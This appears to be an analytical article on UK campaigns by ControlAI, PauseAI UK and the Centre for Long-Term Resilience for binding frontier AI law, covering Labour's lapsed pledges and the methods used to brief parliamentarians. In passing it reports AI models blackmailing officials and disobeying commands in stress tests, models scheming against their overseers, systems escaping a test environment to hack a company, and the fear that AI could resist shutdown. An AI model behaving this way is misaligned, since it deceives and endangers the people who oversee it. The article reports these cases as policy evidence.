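# Campaigns by AI Safety Groups to Win UK Parliamentarians to Binding Rules on Frontier AI

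## The promised AI bill and the groups campaigning for it

Since late 2024, three organisations, ControlAI, PauseAI UK and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, have been trying to persuade British parliamentarians that the most powerful AI systems need binding law. Labour, the governing party, has already promised part of what they want. It fought the 2024 general election on a pledge to regulate the companies that build these systems, and repeated the pledge in softer words in its first programme for government. Ministers had still not introduced a bill when the party changed prime minister in July 2026.

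### The systems and the risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so a regulator who looks at only one use will miss most of what it can do. Only a handful of companies build these models, which makes it easier to argue for a law, because duties on frontier developers would not apply to the great majority of British businesses that only use AI.

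Superintelligence is AI that would surpass humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The House of Lords Library, which writes impartial briefings for peers, treated it as hypothetical in a paper for a debate on 8 January 2026. The paper noted that experts disagree about whether superintelligence could threaten human existence.

The danger behind most of the campaigning is loss of control, which the Library divided into a passive and an active kind. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI systems. This may happen because the systems' decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because staff trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee. In the active kind, an AI system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.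 The Library cited an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a hypothetical company and then put them under stress. Some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. An artificial test like this shows that a model can behave that way, but it is a poor guide to how often one would do so in ordinary work.

At the start of 2026 the Library still reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities they would need. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had already listed AI systems that evade human oversight among potential future risks. He said he was not forecasting film plots, but that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

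### Voluntary commitments and binding regulation

Britain has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. A developer that has promised a government laboratory early access to its new models can stop providing it without breaking any law. Binding regulation would make such commitments legal duties, with penalties for breaking them.

Under the Conservatives in 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, existing regulators applied a set of general principles to AI within their own fields, and leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test next-generation systems before release. The government renamed that body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous behaviour, design checks such as having humans audit whatever an AI monitor flags as suspicious, and fund alignment research. In January 2025 ministers said they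 intended to make AISI a statutory body and would consult on the legislation. A year later, according to the House of Lords Library, the UK still had no law or regulation specific to AI.

A parliamentarian who supports "binding regulation" could have very different measures in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wants compulsory testing of general-purpose systems before deployment, reporting duties for developers, and a power for regulators to step in when a model poses serious risks. ControlAI wants Parliament to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

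### Who can make law at Westminster

A bill normally needs the agreement of both the House of Commons, where elected MPs sit, and the House of Lords, most of whose members hold appointed seats. Ministers largely decide which bills get a serious hearing, because they usually command a majority in the Commons and its rules give government business priority on most sitting days. At the start of each parliamentary session, the King reads out the government's plans for legislation in the King's Speech. The government writes the speech, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Ministers can also introduce bills later that were not in the speech, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Campaigners can therefore infer something about the government's priorities from a bill's absence, but the absence does not change the law.

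Parliamentarians who are not ministers have to work around the ministers' timetable. A backbencher (a member with no post in the government or the opposition leadership team) can introduce a private member's bill, but such bills get little debating time and rarely become law without government support. MPs and peers can also propose amendments to government bills. An amendment changes the law if it wins enough votes, and even if it doesn't, it can oblige a minister to defend a position in debate. Select committees, which are cross-party, can summon a secretary of state to give evidence and then publish recommendations.

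Questions and short debates take the least effort of these tools. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked his own party's government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He opened by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. A minister only has to answer in such a debate, but the answer goes on the public record, and members can quote it if the government later says something different. A campaign that wins over backbenchers and peers gains questions, speeches, votes on amendments and some power to embarrass the government, but not control of the timetable.

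### From Bletchley to the 2024 King's Speech

The promise grew out of an initiative of the previous Conservative government, which hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and launched the AI Safety Institute there. The governments present signed a declaration that deliberate misuse of AI or "unintended issues of control" might create substantial risks, and agreed that understanding these risks was urgent. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the UK signed a further declaration supporting an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The House of Lords Library classes the principles in these declarations as non-statutory, so they did not change British law.

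In February 2024 Labour, then in opposition, promised to go beyond the existing voluntary codes on AI. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said a statutory code would legally require AI companies to share information from their testing, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the same policy as giving the voluntary codes statutory force and requiring frontier developers to release their safety data.

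Labour's manifesto of June 2024 included little of that detail. In the chapter on growth, *Kickstart economic growth*, the party promised to ensure the safe development and use of AI by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence includes a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. It ends a paragraph about a new office to help regulators keep up with technology, shortly after a promise to remove planning barriers to data centres. Labour gave no date and did not say what the companies would have to do.

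Labour won the election, and the King read out its first programme on 17 July 2024. In *The King's Speech 2024* (UK Government, 2024), ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose "requirements" on developers of the most powerful AI models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this somewhat more tentative than the manifesto, which if anything understates the change. The manifesto had promised to introduce "binding regulation", while ministers now promised only to seek to establish legislation for "requirements".

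The layout of the King's Speech also suggests a weaker commitment on AI. The government printed the name of a bill in square brackets after most of its promises of legislation. The sentence on workers' rights, just before the one on AI, is labelled "Employment Rights Bill", but the AI sentence has no label. According to Bird & Bird, the background notes to the speech also gave no indication of what the law would contain. The programme included 40 bills, the most since 2005 by the Institute for Government's count, but AI legislation remained an intention. Campaigners who accuse Labour of breaking its word therefore have a strong case based on the manifesto, but a weaker one based on the King's Speech, in which the government promised only to try.

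### The delays of 2025

The first reported delay came early in 2025, when the trade publication Computing said in *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* that ministers had put the bill off until the summer. Observers had expected it soon after the election. It would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing. The proposal was modest, since leading developers had already agreed to such testing voluntarily, and the main change would have been that they could no longer withdraw.

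On 31 March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, told the Commons in a written answer that the government was still refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". In June *The Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped the short bill they had intended for the current session and would introduce a more comprehensive one in the next. The House of Lords Library later summarised the report for peers.

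On 17 November 2025 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked when the government would publish its consultation and introduce a bill. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (*Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Clark had said nearly eight months earlier that there would be a consultation, but Lloyd did not confirm one and offered to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultations".

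The plan for a comprehensive bill did not last long. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" and not about "a big all-encompassing bill". Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session. Kendall did say that some kind of AI safety legislation was needed, and a week later the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, told MPs that the committee would hold her to it.

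In about a year, the government's plan had changed from a short bill on testing to a comprehensive bill, then to measures for particular problems. Ministers had published no draft of any of these, so campaigners had no government text to attack or improve.

### The 2026 King's Speech and the change of prime minister

Expectations for the new session were low. On 19 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Clark's successor as AI minister, answered a request for a timetable by saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that an AI bill looked unlikely to feature in the May speech.

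The report was right. The official text of 13 May, the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), does not mention artificial intelligence, even in the tentative terms used two years earlier. The background notes, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills and draft bills on subjects ranging from steel nationalisation to ticket touts, but no AI bill.

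The notes on one of the 37, the Regulating for Growth Bill, do mention AI. The bill would let ministers set up "sandboxes", controlled trials in which the authorities temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can test new products in real conditions. The government said it was exploring sandboxes for AI across several sectors, and the bill would allow changes to be made permanent quickly if a trial succeeded. Ministers denied that this was deregulation and promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Even as they describe it, though, the bill is about making room for new uses of AI. The notes mention no new duty on the companies that develop frontier models, although the manifesto pledge was entirely about such duties.

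AI legislation came up again in the Lords on 16 July 2026. In the opening answer, the minister pointed to the Regulating for Growth Bill and the work of AISI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Sir Keir Starmer had four days left as prime minister when his government gave this answer. He had announced his resignation on 22 June, after Labour did badly in the May local elections. Andy Burnham won the party leadership on 17 July and took office on 20 July, when, as Fortune (2026) reported, the King asked him to form a government. He inherited a manifesto pledge made two years earlier and a legislative programme, then two months old, that did not include it.

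### The three groups

ControlAI works mainly by briefing parliamentarians. It is a non-profit led by its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). ControlAI says it has been systematically briefing UK lawmakers since November 2024 about the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. It has reached more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign, though "lawmakers" could also include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Supporters include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who served as the UK's first AI minister, and the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne.

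The organisation also advises members on amendments and debates, gives the public an online tool for contacting their MPs, and runs local chapters for volunteers. Its central demand goes well beyond what Labour promised. If ministers had brought in their short bill on testing in 2024, companies could have kept trying to build superintelligence as long as they let AISI examine the models.

PauseAI UK is the British arm of PauseAI, a protest movement that wants developers to halt work on more powerful AI systems until someone can show that those systems are safe. It mobilises members of the public to approach their own MPs, and it has used parliamentarians' names to put pressure on Google DeepMind as well as on ministers.

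The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, advises officials and select committees, giving them evidence and policy proposals. They would have to work out what a frontier AI law should contain if a government decided to write one.

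## Choosing what to ask parliamentarians to sign

An MP convinced by a briefing still needs something to sign, and its wording affects how many colleagues will join and what response ministers will owe them. ControlAI settled on a four-sentence *Campaign Statement*, which it began showing to parliamentarians in late 2024. The statement commits its supporters to less than some press coverage suggests.

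### The statement, sentence by sentence

ControlAI begins its statement by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They did so in 2023, in a one-sentence declaration from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Read literally, this opening commits a parliamentarian who supports the statement only to the claim that these people gave the warning, which is a matter of record.

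ControlAI takes a signature to mean more than that. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with parliamentarians, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that supporters had "acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk to humanity". Most voters would probably read a signature the same way. She also explains that ControlAI relies on the experts because when an advocate simply asserts that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian asks how, and the advocate lacks the standing to answer convincingly. With a page of famous names to show, the advocate has much less to prove.

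Some parliamentarians reply that company heads exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some company employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This addresses the motives of those giving the warning, but not how likely the danger is, on which experts disagree. Citing famous names can also mislead readers. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) at first reported that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's own campaign, and the publisher had to correct the article.

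The next sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems that advance science and medicine, for boosting growth, innovation and public services. It commits signatories to very little, but it lets a Labour MP sign without seeming to oppose the government's economic plans.

The boldest sentence is the one on security: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Signatories are themselves asserting that such systems "would", rather than "could", compromise security, with no exception for a superintelligence that its developers had learned to control. They take no view on whether or when anyone will build such a system, so a peer who thinks it is fifty years away could sign in good conscience.

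The request comes at the end of the statement, which says Britain can secure the benefits of AI and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI took this wording from Labour's manifesto, not the weaker King's Speech of 2024. Without calling for a ban, a Labour backbencher can sign to ask the government to do what the party promised voters, and an opposition member can sign to point out that it hasn't.

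The statement lacks at least four things that a law would need: a definition of the systems it covers, a regulator, a threshold at which duties begin, and a date. If ministers revived their short bill on compulsory testing, they could fairly claim to have given the signatories what they asked for. If ministers did nothing, they would not miss a deadline, because the statement doesn't set one.

Individual supporters have filled some of these gaps themselves. The Labour MP Alex Sobel argued in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article for the website LabourList, that the promised bill should ban the pursuit of superintelligence and that AISI should be the regulator. Signing the same statement does not commit other signatories to either proposal.

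### Binding rules, a pause or a prohibition

Supporters of binding rules on frontier developers have a stronger case than they had in 2024. According to Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Labour's original policy relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and the company's owners, not elected representatives, decided who could use it. Ritchie adds that a bill could appeal to both Reform UK and Green voters. García Martínez argues that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, just as engineers must show that a bridge will bear its load and drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine. An opponent would have to explain why AI is different, and might answer that engineers know what load a bridge has to carry, while nobody has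 an agreed test for a model that can do so many things.

A Labour MP gives up little on policy by signing such a request. lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* nevertheless rates ControlAI's statement as a high-commitment request. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and their rating looks generous, because their own example of high commitment is public backing for specific legislation and the statement names no bill. A member who signs mostly risks their reputation. When the campaign started, they write, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. How far binding rules would constrain a government depends on their content, which could range from a duty to hand over models for testing to a licence that a regulator can refuse.

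PauseAI's demand is much more exact. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. A system would count if it had more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) replaced the last condition with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. An international agency would have to approve deployments and large training runs. PauseAI calls the pause temporary, but it would last until developers could guarantee safety, and it would be permanent if they never could.

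In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement should organise around a pause because it is the available measure that most directly gives humanity time to deal with the danger. They would support a better measure if one appeared, but they think a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

Anyone signing PauseAI's proposal would need to know whether Britain is supposed to pause before other countries do. Both versions of the proposal say that individual countries can and should pause right now, but also that no country can be expected to risk its competitive advantage alone. PauseAI UK was clearer in 2026, after Liz Kendall said a pause would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". Its director, Joseph Miller, replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology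 Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that "no serious advocate" wanted Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally. The group wants Britain to lead negotiations for an international agreement.

This is probably the hardest of the three requests for an MP to support, because it would stop work that companies are doing now. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who believes a briefing but does nothing, since acting would mean a fight with an industry her own government is courting. They report that Saskia Bricmont, an actual member, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. A British government could impose a pause at home, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but it could only promise to negotiate a global one. In August 2025, PauseAI UK itself asked politicians to sign something easier, a letter criticising Google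 DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. *One year of PauseAI UK* records that 63 signed.

Those who want to prohibit superintelligence say that nobody could benefit from having it. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, but he expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. He argues that no state therefore has an interest in anyone building one. He would start with a ban in the UK and then assemble a coalition of states. The argument works only if governments believe that control is impossible, because a government that trusted its own engineers to manage the system would see an advantage in building it first.

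Peers have also discussed a British precedent for legislating early. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Harding reminded the Lords in January 2026 that Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility research had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. This is a good example of settling a moral question before the technology arrives. But days are easy to count, and no one has agreed on a comparable measure for superintelligence.

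An MP who signs up to a ban on superintelligence goes well beyond Labour's manifesto, but probably takes less political risk than by backing a pause, since no company yet sells superintelligent AI. Sobel argues that the ban would still allow specialised AI to develop. In law it would bind a government tightly, because ministers would have to enforce it against companies they want to attract. Shortly before he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that it might not deliver an international agreement on its own.

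### Many names or an exact text

ControlAI wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti describes the prohibition as national laws together with international agreements modelled on those that restrain nuclear weapons. ControlAI also invites members of the public to ask their MPs for such a law, but the statement it asks MPs to sign mentions only regulation.

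Every extra detail in a statement gives someone a reason not to sign it. A member who wants compulsory testing may not want a ban, and a member who wants a ban may not trust AISI to enforce it. Both can sign a text that leaves these matters open. But when the campaign later needs votes for a particular clause, its supporters will not have agreed on one.

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement first and argued for the ban afterwards. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the statement as a way to raise awareness and build a coalition, and says that conversations turned to the ban as parliamentarians came to understand the problem.

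The risk is that people will cite the signatures as support for something the signatories never endorsed. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (2026), Kamal Ahmed of Fortune said more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but the statement contains no such request.

García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and to compromise on the rest. ControlAI treated the word "extinction" as essential. The first staffers and MPs who saw the draft said nobody would sign it, and she admits she sometimes believed them. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed, so the word did not prevent the text from winning support. ControlAI did not try a milder version alongside it, so it is unknown whether one would have attracted many more signatures.

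There is a little evidence on how much support campaigns lose by asking for something more specific. In March 2026, according to lgonza, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment by Sobel on emergency powers to shut down AI systems, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement. But an amendment doesn't need many names, so the gap may not reflect a difference in support. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* defines superintelligent systems as those that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and calls for an international prohibition. Its list of supporters has 13 entries, one of them on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs, but that campaign is newer. As a counterexample, the British climate group Zero Hour won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a specific bill, though it took five and a half years and the issue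 was one they already knew well.

Even the Canadian definition would be hard to enact, because it describes the damage a system could do, and a regulator would need something to measure before the damage happened. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on that kind of detail with officials, who do not need a text that a hundred politicians can sign.

### Who signed, and why

ControlAI announced on 9 December 2025 that it had passed 100 supporters (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). The total included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster. lgonza reports that by 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

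ControlAI's published list is slightly shorter, with 44 MPs and 44 peers. It doesn't give parties, so the MPs' parties here are taken from the 2024 general election results. Labour has 25 of the MPs, the Scottish National Party five, the Greens and Plaid Cymru four each, and the Conservatives three. The Liberal Democrats, Northern Ireland's Alliance Party and its Social Democratic and Labour Party have one each. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 has signed, compared with three of 121 Conservatives and one of 72 Liberal Democrats. The campaign is cross-party, but few MPs from the two largest opposition parties have signed. The Lords list is more balanced, with more than a dozen Conservatives, several Liberal Democrats and two bishops.

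Signatories who have explained their positions want different measures. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative former AI minister, wants explicit rules for systems that pose existential risks, including off-switches and independent oversight, according to TechRepublic. Browne wants a ban. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that he had joined an international call for "red lines", which would include a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, and strong public support (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Lord Hunt argues for both a moratorium and targeted regulation in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

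Baroness Berger, another Labour peer, told Ahmed that Britain was completely reliant on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include both serious investment in British AI and guardrails on superintelligence. A PauseAI supporter would find that investment hard to accept.

ControlAI's page prominently features three of the best-known signatories, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online; Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary; and Anneliese Dodds, a Labour former minister. It publishes no explanation from any of them. Their signatures show that they accept the text, but not whether extinction, national security or the broken promise persuaded them.

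### Extinction and present harms

The statement does not mention deepfakes, lost jobs or chatbots that harm their users. Critics of campaigns like ControlAI's say that talk of extinction distracts from such problems. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the journalist Evie Breese writes that British lawmakers face "two competing priorities": preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with damage already being done. She says warnings of extinction sound urgent, but AI has already caused "tangible harms", including damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have escalated into warfare. She does not blame the campaigners for the neglect of these harms.

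ControlAI's own experience gives the objection some support. García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and that hardly anyone in these offices has time to research AI. An office that can follow only one AI issue may well drop that issue to take up superintelligence.

Her reply is that present harms have brought parliamentarians to the subject. After AI tools made sexualised deepfakes easy to produce on a large scale, some members began to doubt that existing law was adequate and wanted to understand more. ControlAI had itself campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. This shows that concern about one harm can lead to concern about another, though mostly from present harms to extinction, which suits ControlAI. It is less clear that a member who is first worried about extinction goes on to do more about deepfakes.

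PauseAI UK says it concentrates on future systems because it considers those risks the most severe and expects to grow faster that way. It treats job losses and autonomous weapons as important in themselves, but also as a "stepping stone" towards confronting the risk of extinction. In February 2026 it nonetheless marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and each group brought roughly the same number of people. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers demanded that company heads publicly support a pause, so the joint protest adopted PauseAI's remedy.

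LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) raises a separate worry about stirring up the public at all. It accepts that extreme risks deserve serious attention, but warns that public pressure is likely to make policy "more reactive" as politicians follow the current public mood.

Future and present dangers have also become harder to separate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Breese cites later reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. These harms have already happened, and they involve the loss of control that ControlAI warns about. A law to prevent them would have to put duties on frontier developers, which both Labour's manifesto and the campaign statement call for.

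## Recruiting MPs and peers through direct briefings

In September 2024, ControlAI had a statement for parliamentarians to sign but no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers did the UK work, and the group held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before meeting ControlAI went on to sign.

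These figures come from ControlAI and from people who work with it. lgonza and a co-author compiled them from the group's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff. Some ControlAI staff helped found the writers' group, Torchbearer Community, and the writers invited ControlAI to comment on their draft before publication. They disclose all of this. Outsiders can check the signatures, because ControlAI publishes the names, but they cannot check how many meetings took place or how many ended in refusal.

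### A sales funnel for politicians

ControlAI describes its method as a five-step funnel: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally some action in Parliament. The funnel is modelled on company sales, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They complain that work on AI risk has depended too much on gifted individuals, who may write an influential book but can't publish one every week. ControlAI wanted goals that it could count and pursue repeatedly. Signatures suit this better than good conversations with MPs, which leave nothing to count, and each signature makes the next a little easier to get.

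Miotti and colleagues say they could give such a number to a recent graduate with instructions to "make it go up", with no danger of self-deception about progress. That is too confident, because an adviser can raise the total by approaching people who sign easily, and a rarely seen peer or a member of a devolved legislature counts as much as a former cabinet minister.

The claim that the method works without unusual talent is harder to judge. García Martínez says she had personally delivered over 150 parliamentary meetings by February 2026, so she must have attended nearly all the meetings in the UK total. A campaign that copied the method without her might do worse. On the other hand, ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, so a newcomer can at least get the meetings.

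### Getting through the door

García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which was slow and produced a short list. Writing to members with no known interest worked better than she expected. It took little effort, and many accepted briefings because their offices were too small to research the subject, and some peers have no staff.

García Martínez's main advice is to keep writing. Parliamentarians receive so many messages that an unanswered email is weak evidence of disinterest, and a reply may depend on which message is at the top of the inbox when they check it. She says that nobody has been angry with her for following up, and that some have thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she asks which colleagues might be interested, and requests an introduction if she has trouble reaching them. She has also secured meetings by greeting members by name in the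 lobby.

The first ten signatures were the hardest, because early signatories had no colleagues to point to and took a bigger risk. The total then grew steadily to about 40 or 50 as the advisers gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. In February 2026 García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

That wasn't true of signatures, though it may be true of speeches and press coverage. ControlAI took 12 to 15 months, depending on the start date, to pass 100 supporters in December 2025, or about seven or eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. The advisers may have been busy with debates and legislation by then, or they may have already reached the members who were easiest to persuade.

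### What members knew and what they heard

A typical briefing lasted 45 minutes, with two people from ControlAI in the room. Of the 140 introductory briefings García Martínez had given by February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

Few of the parliamentarians briefed knew much about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Several offices welcomed a meeting about the risks of AI and said technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits.

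After showing the list of experts who have warned of extinction, the advisers explain why those experts are worried. Their most memorable line is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they produce a modern AI system by training a neural network on enormous amounts of data, and they can learn little about how it works by inspecting it. Many parliamentarians had assumed that a system that deceives its users must have been programmed to do so, and were very surprised to learn that no engineer had done this.

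To show that such behaviour occurs, García Martínez cites a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The study showed that frontier models can scheme against the people in charge of them, but it has the same limits as the blackmail experiment in the House of Lords Library's briefing. She also quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Labour MPs can repeat his warning without departing from the party line.

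Other briefing material is meant to show that voters care. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to design, 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. These answers show broad approval, but not that anyone would change their vote over AI. Members also respond well to newspaper articles, and often ask to keep the ones García Martínez shows them.

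She wants members to leave with an argument they can repeat, since a constituent or a journalist may ask why they signed. She therefore keeps about 80% of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest, preferably on staffers, who ask more questions and are more open about what they did not understand. She judges what works by watching when people take notes or lose interest. Her judgement reflects a lot of practice, but she did not compare how many members signed after hearing different versions.

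Before her first meeting, she expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently. But a background in computing, an interest in problems that need international cooperation, or a child working in technology mattered more than party. Yet only three Conservative MPs appear on ControlAI's published list. Conservatives who agree to a briefing may well react much as Labour members do, but their reactions are weak evidence of how the rest of their party would respond.

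### Why members held back

About half of the previously uncommitted members did not sign, and their reasons are mostly unknown. García Martínez points out that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that her argument is stupid. She therefore pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as signing, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. This helps her recognise support, but she learns much less about refusals. She can report the objections she heard, though some may have come from people who later signed.

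Some members could not see how the chatbot they knew could threaten humanity. Others trusted companies to restrain themselves. One said that if a firm was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez asked in reply whether boards always prevent harm, though a sceptic could ask the same about regulators.

Another, more defeatist objection was that Parliament could not control something as powerful as advanced AI when it had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so Parliament should act before then. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that Parliament would be any better at enforcing a law on AI than it has been with social media.

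The complaint that most changed her approach came from a parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A backbencher can press a council about a poor bus service, but has no obvious way to stop a company in California. She now tells members early in the meeting what they could do next.

### From a signature to a speech

As its list of supporters grew, ControlAI also began to count public declarations. A declaration counts only if the politician makes it after a personal briefing and explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or the prevention of superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues report 21 declarations in the UK at a time when the campaign statement had 120 supporters. One person can make several declarations, so at most about one supporter in six had made one. A declaration that followed a briefing wasn't necessarily caused by it, since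 AI was in the news throughout.

Declarations and parliamentary action take more than one conversation, but only a small share of García Martínez's meetings by February 2026 were follow-ups. Most members had one formal briefing, with any further contact by email or in passing. She recalls an MP who offered to fetch coffee when a short meeting was already running late. She declined because of the queue, but her colleague accepted and later explained that an adviser who rushes through the talking points looks like a salesperson.

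The last step has produced debates in the Lords, an amendment and a private member's bill. By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers were willing to ask the new prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This request was far more specific than the campaign statement, and the number who agreed suggests that support does not collapse when the wording becomes more demanding.

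### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also recruits through its online tool for contacting MPs. The group's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits those emails with five to ten signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

In the group's impact report, Andrea Miotti gives a much larger total of more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people. That total combines the United States and the UK, so the lower figure is a better measure of the British campaign.

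The emails may have contributed to more signatures than are credited to them. García Martínez says they made the issue more prominent for MPs, who then found it easier to engage when they saw trusted colleagues doing so. An MP who has heard from several constituents may be more likely to accept a briefing, and ControlAI would then credit the signature to the meeting. But most of this activity dates from the second half of 2025 or later, so it can't explain the early recruits. It also doesn't put the same pressure on peers, who have no constituents.

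### What the conversion rate leaves out

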